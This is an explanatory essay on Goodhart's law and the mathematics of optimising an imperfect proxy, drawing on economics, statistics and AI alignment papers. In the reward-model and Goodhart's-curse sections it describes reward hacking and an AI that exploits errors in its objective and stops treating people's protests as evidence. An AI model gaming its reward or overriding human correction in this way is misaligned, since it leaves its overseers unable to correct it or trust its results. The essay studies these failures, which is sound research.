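# Goodhart's law and the failure of optimal solutions: what happens when a proxy is optimised

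## What is Goodhart's law, and in what ways can an optimal solution fail?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people start aiming at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and people now apply it to schools, hospitals, companies and AI systems. For example, a teacher who wants pupils to learn cannot see learning directly, so she rewards good marks on homework. For most pupils, good marks and learning go together, but a pupil who only wants the reward can copy from a classmate. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the same problem in AI. If the teacher ranks the class by marks, the pupil who copied may come top without having learned anything.

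### The wording of the law

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, about the money-supply targets that central banks had adopted to control inflation. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), his account of how the phrase arose, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

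The version most people quote came later and from another field. Hoskin stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities.

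Goodhart was describing what happens to a relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and inflation, when an authority changes one to control the other. Strathern's version is easier to remember but less exact. It leaves out the second quantity and the hedge "tend to", so it covers anything that people score.

Neither version of the law implies that the thing people care about gets worse. A measure can stop being informative while the world improves, so a claim of harm needs separate evidence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), some proxies never become harmful, and stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target.

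In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits the American psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort what it monitors.

### The basic terms

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy is the measurable quantity that someone optimises in its place. In a classroom, the true objective is learning and the proxy is marks. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. A college exerts far more of it by choosing the best of 40,000 applicants on an entrance test than by choosing the best of four, and applicants who drill for the test for two years add more. Overoptimisation begins when extra pressure stops improving the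 true objective and starts to lower it.

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that sets what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action. "Always brake at amber" is a policy, and so is a chatbot answering a question one way 70% of the time and another way 30%. A reward is a number that scores the agent's behaviour, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour with a higher reward. In a video game, the programmer can use the points as the reward. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers collect human judgements of sample answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model is a proxy. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, as a student does by copying homework to get a good mark.

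Developers often try to keep training from wandering too far. They start from trusted behaviour, the reference policy, and penalise the system for moving away from it. The usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀ choosing among replies x, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

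where the sum runs over all possible replies. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two replies by a coin flip and the new policy gives the first one 90% of the time. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. An unchanged policy scores 0, and a policy that always gives the first reply scores about 0.69. If the new policy ever gives a reply that had probability zero under the reference policy, the divergence is infinite. A limit on KL divergence therefore confines the system to things the reference policy might have done anyway, however rarely.

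### Three gaps

People often say "optimisation failed" when they mean quite different things. One is the proxy gap, where the option that is best by the proxy is not the best by the true objective. Suppose a delivery firm wants parcels in its customers' hands, but tells its software to minimise driving time when planning a van's round of thirty stops. The quickest round reaches half the customers while they are at work. The map may be perfect and the search exact, but the firm gave the software the wrong objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that a policy that maximises the expected value of a measure need not maximise the expected value of the target, even if the two correlate in the data someone looked at beforehand.

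Even if the firm fixes the objective, the plan can still fail if the software's map shows a bridge as open when the council closed it last month. The plan is optimal on the map, but the van has to stop at a barrier. We can call this the model gap, where a solution fails because the model on which it is optimal is wrong about the world.

A plan can fall short even when the objective and the map are both right. Thirty stops can be ordered in more than 10³² ways, too many for any computer to try one by one. A planner that relies on quick rules of thumb will return a decent round, but it may not be the best. The theoretical optimum is the option that scores highest on the stated objective, given unlimited data, computation and freedom of choice. The implemented solution is the option that a real procedure returns. The difference between the two is the implementation gap. Theories that use idealised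 optimisation assume an agent that always finds the exact best option, so they leave this gap out.

AI systems can have all of these gaps at once. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates two of them. It argues that a trained system does not satisfy the objective its developers trained it on, and that this objective is at best a proxy for what they wanted.

The distinction matters because each gap needs a different repair. A firm closes the proxy gap by rewriting the objective, the model gap by getting a better map, and the implementation gap by searching longer. The gaps also don't simply add up, so closing one can make the outcome worse. For example, a planner that searches poorly may settle on a round that is slower than the best one but happens to catch more customers at home. If the firm then buys a faster computer and keeps its old objective, it closes the implementation gap but delivers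 fewer parcels, because the faster round finds fewer customers at home.

### How close a proxy has to be

An imperfect proxy can still be a safe one. Write V(x) for the true value of an option x and U(x) for its proxy score, and suppose that the proxy is never off by more than some amount ε (epsilon), so that |U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε for every option. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the option with the highest proxy score. Then

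V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) − ε ≥ U(x*) − ε ≥ V(x*) − 2ε.

The two outer steps use the error limit, once at each option. The middle step holds because x̂ has the highest proxy score, so U(x̂) is at least U(x*). Maximising the proxy instead of the true objective therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss can reach 2ε when the proxy score is ε too low for the best option and ε too high for another. With ε = 1, for example, options worth 10 and 8 can both score 9, and choosing the second loses 2.

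The argument also applies to the other gaps. If U is the value that a model predicts, the same proof bounds the loss from a faulty model. If a search stops at an option whose proxy score is within δ of the maximum, the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

The bound assumes that U and V are on the same scale, which marks and learning are not. But converting the proxy scores with any formula that preserves their order doesn't change which option scores highest, so the proxy only needs to be close to the true value after some such conversion.

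It is much harder to make the limit hold for every option. Suppose a million options have true values between 0 and 50, and a proxy scores all of them correctly except one worthless option, which it scores at 100. The average error is 0.0001, but an optimiser will always pick the worthless option, which loses 50 if the best option is worth 50.

It is possible to say where the error must sit. Let x₀ be a familiar option on which somebody has checked the proxy. Since U(x̂) is at least U(x₀),

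V(x₀) − V(x̂) ≤ [V(x₀) − U(x₀)] + [U(x̂) − V(x̂)].

If the check was sound, the first bracket is small, so optimisation can leave things much worse than the familiar option only if the proxy badly overrates the option that the optimiser selects. (A proxy that underrates the best option can instead cause a missed opportunity, because the optimiser passes over that option.) A proxy can therefore do a lot of damage if it is accurate only for the options people have checked, but not if it is roughly accurate for all of them. When the options are all the texts a chatbot might write, nobody can check them all, so nobody knows ε.

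### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can make a proxy so wrong at the selected option, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so admits only those states of the world whose metric passes a threshold. Raising the threshold adds optimisation pressure.

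In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise. An option with a very high score probably has a high true value, but noise probably also raised its score, so its true value will predictably be lower than the score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who is shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this proxy gap unavoidable for any inexact metric.

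It is also the mildest variant. In their simple model, with bell-curve noise, the options that pass a high threshold are still better on average than the rest, so the result is disappointing but not harmful. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the original post, denies that this is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, since higher scores still indicate better options on average. This may not hold if the noise is heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than in a bell curve.

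The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose x units of fertiliser improve a crop by x − 0.01x². A farmer who has tried only up to 10 units sees a nearly straight line and concludes that each unit adds about one unit of crop. If a planning program maximises the crop on that basis and has 100 units available, it will use all 100 and predict a gain of 100. The real gain is zero, and the best dose was 50 units, for a gain of 25. This is a model gap, because the fitted line was wrong outside the range of the data. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than its makers designed it for. This is a proxy gap, because the measurement itself is wrong at the extreme.

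In the causal variant, the regulator's action breaks the link. A planner who puts windmills where the wind is strongest may build so many that they slow the wind. This is a model gap, because the wind map was accurate when the planner drew it but no longer is. A teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them in the register creates a proxy gap, because the marks rise without the pupils learning more.

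Something similar can happen with AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that when developers train a model on public data that contains the test questions, its score rises and becomes less correlated with the underlying ability. But a weaker correlation does not always mean a worse outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests then correlate less than before, though the pupils may be no worse off.

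The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. The officials had a proxy gap, because the number of dead cobras could rise without making the town safer, and a model gap, because they had not foreseen the breeding. The second party need not be malicious. In *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, a researcher describes academics who manage their publication portfolios and optimise their teaching indicators, some of them just to survive in a demanding system.

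The four variants often occur together, and there are other ways to sort the cases. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* identifies several kinds that the four-variant scheme does not highlight, many of which involve one party acting on behalf of another. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* classifies the causes by the three features named in its title.

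All four variants concern the proxy gap or the model gap, and none concerns the implementation gap. They describe what happens as selection on a metric gets stronger, but do not address how strongly any real procedure selects or whether it gets close to the optimum of the objective it was given.

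## Why does the top-scoring option disappoint, and when does choosing it do harm?

A firm that hires the applicant with the highest score on an aptitude test will usually get someone who is able and was also lucky on the day. The new employee then turns out to be less able than the score suggested, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Whether this harms the firm or only disappoints it depends on how often the scores contain very large errors, and on whether the errors are larger for bad applicants than for good ones.

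### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose we draw options at random, and each has a true value G and a proxy score M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. Suppose also that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their variances are a and b respectively.

If an option scores m, what is it worth on average? A score of m arises when the true value is some g and the error is m − g. Since the two are independent, the probability density of that combination is proportional to

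exp(−g²/2a) · exp(−(m − g)²/2b).

As a function of g this is another bell curve, and its centre is the g that makes g²/2a + (m − g)²/2b as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives g/a = (m − g)/b, so the centre is at g = m · a/(a + b). The correlation between G and M is ρ = a/√(a(a + b)), and its square is a/(a + b). So

E[G | M] = ρ²M,

where E[G | M] means the average true value of options with score M.

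If a and b are both 1, then ρ² is ½, and on average half of any score is error. The highest of 1,000 scores will be about 4.6, and the applicant with that score will be worth about 2.3. The best of the 1,000 applicants is worth about 3.2, so the firm gets roughly 0.9 less than it would without the noise. Still, an applicant with a score of 4.6 has less than one chance in a thousand of being below average.

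Looking at more candidates helps:

| Candidates | Average top score | Average true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The disappointment grows with the number of candidates, but the true value grows too. There is no overoptimisation here at any level of pressure.

The score is less informative among the top scorers. Its correlation with ability is 0.71 across all applicants, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers. A manager who compares test scores with performance among the people the firm hired may conclude that the test is nearly worthless, even though it was useful for screening out the other 99%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with bell curves this correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely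 slowly.

### The optimizer's curse

The disappointment doesn't depend on bell curves. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. They assume that each estimate is unbiased, so if somebody estimated the same option many times, the estimates would average out at its true value. The decision maker should nevertheless expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate. The reason fits on one line:

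average true value of the chosen option ≤ true value of the best option = average estimate of the best option ≤ average of the highest estimate.

The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased. The last step holds because the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the best option. Although each estimate is unbiased on its own, choosing the highest one favours options whose errors happened to be positive.

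In a simple example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the average shortfall would be around 2.

The effect shrinks when some options are better than others. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07. These are corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), who first printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in their simulation.

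### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down how the true values are likely to be spread (the prior) and how accurate the estimates are. She then uses Bayes' rule to correct each estimate and ranks the options by the corrected values, called posterior means. If the true values and the estimation errors both follow bell curves, and the prior mean is μ, the corrected estimate is μ + ρ²(M − μ). This is the formula from the hiring example, extended to allow an average value other than zero.

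If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the correction changes no rankings. The decision maker picks the same option but expects a more modest result. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of the paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest says 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

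To use the correction well, the analyst has to know both how large the errors tend to be and how much the true values vary. The dice produce errors with a standard deviation of about 8. If you expect a noisy box to hold 45 coins, give or take 5, Bayes' rule reduces the 60 to about 49, and you correctly take the first box. If you expect 45 coins, give or take 10, it reduces the 60 only to about 54, and you wrongly take the noisy box.

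Another commenter on the same page reasonably objects that the corrected values are still estimates, so they must suffer from the same problem. Smith and Winkler answer that the raw estimates are right on average for a given set of true values, while the corrected ones are right on average for a given set of estimates, which is what the decision maker has when she chooses. Picking the highest corrected estimate therefore adds no further bias, provided the prior is right.

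Where there are many similar options, the analyst can use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to get the prior from the options themselves, by estimating how much their true values vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a little-read paper on decision trees a year later. A firm with records of thousands of past employees can use it, but a government choosing among three unprecedented projects has too few similar cases to estimate from.

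Statisticians have since worked on the same problem for experiments. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) points out that selecting the best policy in a randomised trial makes both the estimate and the usual confidence intervals unreliable, and it constructs better intervals. No correction is best in every case. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports simulations, partly based on data from an online testing platform, in which the winner's uncorrected result was the best estimate when the treatments differed a lot. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, was better when the treatments were similar.

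### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to machines and coined the name "Goodhart's curse". *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, explains it. Suppose people have true values V and use some learning method to convey them to an AI, which ends up with a utility function U that gives every outcome a number. Even if U is an unbiased estimate of V, an AI that looks for the plan with the highest U will tend to pick plans that U overrates. This can happen without the AI intending to cheat. A more capable AI compares more plans, so it will come across rarer and larger errors.

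So far this could be mere disappointment, as in the hiring example. The entry credits Scott Garrabrant with the observation that when U and V follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. According to the entry, nobody had yet stated convincingly when the curse applies.

But one of its examples shows how real harm can arise. An agent has ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, with a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten, so an agent that chooses it gets about −17 on average. Choosing at random would give −5. The agent does worse than chance, even though all the errors follow ordinary bell curves, because the errors are larger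 for the bad actions.

An agent that knew which estimates were very noisy could discount them. Arbital argues that this remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of the error sizes, and that a wide enough search will find the flaws in those too. The same problem applies to an AI that treats U only as an estimate of some formal target T and becomes more confident about T as it learns, because people wrote T and it may differ from V. In the entry's example, T is defined by what human brains want most, and an advanced AI discovers that this is heroin. By then the AI is certain about T, so it no longer treats people's protests as evidence.

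This argument is weaker than it first appears. The 2ε bound means flaws that are small for every option can make the chosen option only slightly worse than the best one, however wide the search. The argument therefore holds only if the flaws are large for at least some options, so it matters how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a bell curve, each step further out is far less likely than the one before. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

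Suppose half the options are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth 0. The error has mean zero and variance 1. In one version it follows a bell curve, and in another it is heavy-tailed, with density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). A third version, with an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, is on the borderline between the two. This is the chance that an option with a given score is a good one:

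| Score | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 86% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A bad option scores 10 only if its error is 10, while a good option needs an error of only 9. With a bell curve, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so an option that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With the heavy tail, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so we learn little from a score of 10 about which kind of option we have. In the exponential case, the ratio is about 2.7 whatever the score.

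With the heavy-tailed error, options that score about 1.6 are the most likely to be good, and 87% of them are. Above that, the higher the score, the less likely the option is to be good. This is overoptimisation, even though nobody has gamed the score and the relationship between score and value is the same for every option.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They picture optimisation as picking at random among the options that score at least t, and then let t grow. Suppose the following hold:

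- G and ξ are independent, and G has a finite mean.
- ξ is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
- The tail of G is sufficiently lighter than the tail of ξ. Formally, tᵖ · P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

Then the expected true value goes back to E[G], the average for an option picked at random, because selection ends up acting only on the error.

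The proof groups the options that pass the threshold t by the size of G. For modest values of G, the error's tail is so flat that a slightly better option is barely more likely to pass, so the options that pass have the same mix of values as before selection. G and ξ are very unlikely to both be fairly large, and G rarely gets near t on its own because its tail is lighter than the error's. So almost everything that passes is an ordinary option with an enormous error. The paper also shows that a KL penalty does not rule this out when the error is heavy-tailed.

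A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. If G and ξ are independent, G has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) goes to zero as t grows, then the expected true value rises without limit. The tail of G can otherwise have any shape. Bell-curve errors meet the condition on ξ, and so do errors that can never exceed some fixed size.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine the case where G and ξ are independent and both follow heavy-tailed power laws, with densities proportional to g^−γ and x^−β (both exponents greater than 3). If G has the heavier tail (γ < β), the correlation between score and true value among the top options goes to 1. A very high score may therefore be an excellent sign in a field where a few options really are hundreds of times better than the rest. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options eventually turns negative. This happens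 because a bad option needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error that passes a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. The bad options that pass therefore tend to do so by a wider margin.

It is hard to give a general rule for how much selection is needed before this happens. When G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is small and follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the trouble starts roughly when the fraction selected is as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of G. If the correlation between the proxy and G is 0.99, that is roughly the top 14%. When they gave G a power law too, the trouble began only at around the top one in four million, although the error was also much smaller than in the first case.

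### When the error depends on the true value

*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a result in which the chooser ends up no worse off than with a random pick. The same limit holds whenever errors are independent of true value. An option with true value g passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − g, and the chance of that never falls as g rises. Learning that an option passed therefore never lowers its expected true value. The chooser may still do worse than she would have done with milder selection.

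Choosing the top-scoring option does active harm only if the error depends on the true value, as it does for the agent with ten actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the true value G is never positive and −G has an exponential distribution. The error follows a power law whose tail gets heavier as G gets worse. They adjust the error to have mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, so checking the average or spread of the errors would not reveal a problem. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without bound.

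This proves that unlimited harm is possible, but in this construction the expected true value falls very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. An average option is worth −1, and a threshold of 10⁴⁰ would lower the expected value only to around −10, so the theorem is not a forecast of infinite disaster.

Dependence can also do harm quickly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two particular cases and sorts the possible outcomes. If the proxy stays correlated with G among the top options and the expected value of G rises to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign regime, the correlation fades to zero but the expected value of G still rises to its maximum. In the weak regime, the expected value of G stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong regime it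 falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" differently, for any case where the correlation among the top options turned negative, even if G only returned to its baseline.

The benign case is the hiring example with dependence allowed. G and ξ follow a joint bell curve with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is about m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This grows without limit as m rises, because a + c must be positive when a is larger than b. If a + c were negative, G would fall as the score rose, but the proxy would also be negatively correlated with G among ordinary options, and anyone who tested it would notice. So with a joint bell curve, a proxy that works for ordinary options also works for extreme ones.

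In the strong case, G is exponential with mean 1, and the error follows a power law and tends to be large when G is small. With one choice of constants (b = 3 and η = 1 in the paper's notation), about one option in 900 scores above 30, and those options are worth only about 0.001 on average, so even modest selection removes almost all the value. A lighter tail makes G fall faster in this example, so whether heavy tails are worse than light ones depends on how the error and the true value are connected.

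Kwa and colleagues give an example without heavy tails in which making the proxy exact for the best options makes it worse at selecting them. The true value G follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2 when G is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If the error were equally large for every option, the expected true value would rise without limit as selection got stricter. Here it approaches a finite limit, because a score of 20 almost certainly comes from a middling option with a huge error. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1, since a higher G still makes a high score more likely among the middling options.

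### Who knows the tail of the error?

All these theorems depend on the distribution of the error, which nobody knows in practice. Kwa and colleagues gathered some evidence by testing two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot, then used a search method to look for text with unusually high rewards. The distribution of rewards mostly looked close to a bell curve, although one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. The search found no extreme rewards.

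This is mildly reassuring, but they measured the tail of the reward, not the error, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. They also couldn't search more than a tiny part of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ or more possible texts. Their result also seems to conflict with earlier experiments, in which stronger optimisation eventually reduced the true value. If reward models had light-tailed errors that were independent of the true value, stronger optimisation should keep improving it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. If so, a light tail gives much less protection than the theorems seem to imply.

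El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise when an algorithm changes the world it is judged in. They simulate a recommender system that adjusts its suggestions according to a user's replies, while the user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The designers get everything right except the strength of this drift, which they underestimate. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, has a true value of 986, while the best version has a true value of 56,539. The discrepancies between the measure and true satisfaction appear to be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this toy model as evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the top-scoring option can be terrible even when the measure correlates highly with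 true satisfaction.

They list as open problems how to estimate the error's tail from a sample and how to tell whether the error is independent of the true value. Measuring an error requires knowing the option's true value, and Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in real settings we have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy. Even when people can check individual options, they can check only a few. Suppose a proxy has small bell-curve errors, except for one option in a million, where the error is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. An auditor who checks 10,000 options at random has a 99% chance of seeing none of the exceptions. An optimiser that compares a billion options will come across about a thousand of them and choose the one with the largest error.

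## Why does maximising a partial measure sacrifice what it leaves out?

A proxy can do harm even if every measurement is exact. Suppose a university department rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish, and counts the papers correctly. At first the staff work harder and produce more good research. But their hours are limited, so eventually they can publish more only by writing less original papers, or by publishing the same result several times with small changes. Correcting for noise can't fix this, because the harm comes from leaving out originality, which takes time that could go into more papers.

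### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this situation. They describe the state of the world, s, by n numbers, one for each feature that people care about. The model has four parts:

- The true value V(s) rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
- A cost function c(s) also rises with every feature, and only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are possible. This is the shared budget of time, money or attention.
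- Each feature has a floor, a lowest level to which it can fall.
- The proxy U depends on only k of the n features, where k is smaller than n, and it rises with each of those k.

All three functions are continuous. An optimiser starts from an initial state and moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can get. The model makes no other assumption about the route.

Now suppose the optimiser has settled on a state in which some unmentioned feature, such as originality, is still above its floor.

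1. Lower originality slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on originality.
2. The cost falls, because it rises and falls with every feature. There is now some budget to spare.
3. Spend it on a feature that the proxy does include, such as the number of papers. Since the cost function is continuous, some small increase will fit within the budget.
4. The proxy is now higher than before, so the first state did not maximise it.

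A state that maximises the proxy must therefore have every unmentioned feature at its lowest possible value. This holds however much people value originality, because the argument doesn't use V. Neth later pointed out that, for the same reason, the result also covers a proxy that people choose only because it correlates with what they want.

Reducing an omitted feature to its minimum is not necessarily harmful. If the feature has little value and takes many resources to provide, the minimum may be the best level for it.

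Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. No feature can fall below zero, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. The best state has every feature at 5, for a total of 20. An optimiser that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. If the site started with values of 2, 4, 6 and 6, its total would fall from 18 to 14.1.

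### A two-feature example

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a smaller example with two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. The true value is x + y, and the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature doubles the amount of the budget that feature uses. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

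The optimiser ends where y = 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 19 for 2ˣ, and x is about 4.25. If the world starts at (3, 3), its true value falls from 6 to 4.25. Here is one route it could take:

| x | y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step raises x without lowering y, because the starting state uses only 16 of the 20 available. After that, any increase in x lowers y, and by a growing amount. At (3.58, 3), a small increase in x lowers y by 1.5 times as much. At (4, 2), the loss in y is 4 times the gain in x, and just before the end it is 19 times.

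If the world starts at (2, 2), the optimiser reaches the same corner, but the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Whether it overoptimises along the way depends on its route. If it raises x alone until the budget runs out, it reaches (4, 2), which is worth 6, and then loses most of that gain on the way to the corner. An optimiser that moves to the corner in a straight line raises the true value slightly all the way.

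So the harm starts once the budget runs out. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most real organisations are already at that point. Its example is the story of Soviet planners who judged a nail factory by the number of nails it made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If the factory could have made more nails without making them smaller or weaker, it would probably have done so already, since nobody would object. Every remaining change improves one thing at the expense of another, a state economists call a Pareto optimum. Pushing for more nails from there must worsen size or strength. If the factory was making too few nails out of perfectionism, that trade can be an improvement at first, but not if the planners keep pushing.

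A reader commenting on the post proposes an example similar to Neth's, with a circle as the budget. According to the reply, x is a good guide everywhere inside the circle and misleads only at the edge. People may choose such proxies because they test them while there is slack in the budget and find that they work.

### When the loss has no limit

In the two-feature example, the damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below 0. If it could fall to −100, the budget would still keep happiness, x, below 4.33, so the optimiser would give up 100 units of beauty for an extra 0.07 units of happiness. The true value would end at about −96.

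Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that low enough floors make the loss as large as you like if and only if, for every number v, the set of states that are within the budget and have a true value of at least v, ignoring the floors, is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or brings the true value below v. More exactly, the loss can be made as large as you like in the sense that, for any incomplete proxy, any v and any unmentioned feature, there is some level such that if the feature's floor lies below it, the optimiser ends with a true value of v or less.

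The proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss starts with the states worth at least v. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the optimiser can move from that state to another by lowering the unmentioned feature a little and raising a measured one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least v, so it must be worth less than v. The same is true of every state that scores higher still, so an optimiser that keeps going will end up with a state worth less than v.

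Diminishing returns and rising costs both help to bring the condition about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of feature i as

(∂V/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ),

which is the value of a little more of the feature per unit of budget. Compactness holds if the sensitivity of every feature falls towards zero as the feature grows, provided that V and c are both sums of separate terms for each feature and that extra amounts of a feature never become almost free. An optimiser that pours the whole budget into a few features then gets less and less for it.

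Neth gives a case where the condition fails. The true value is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Each extra unit of y displaces one unit of x and is worth twice as much, so reducing x to its floor maximises the true value, wherever that floor is.

### Neth's two conditions

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies do harm. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm at the floors that actually exist. The two-feature example satisfies compactness, but a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off.

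The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any true value that has a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y by 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps every total to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The optimiser still does harm from (3, 3), as before. But every state is now worth more than 0, so the set of states worth at least 0 contains everything within the budget. That set extends forever in the direction of less happiness and less beauty, so it is not compact.

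This second objection is a slightly unfair criticism of the theorem, which is about unlimited loss, because loss can't be unlimited if the true value has a lower limit. But it counts against compactness as a general account of when proxies do harm.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.
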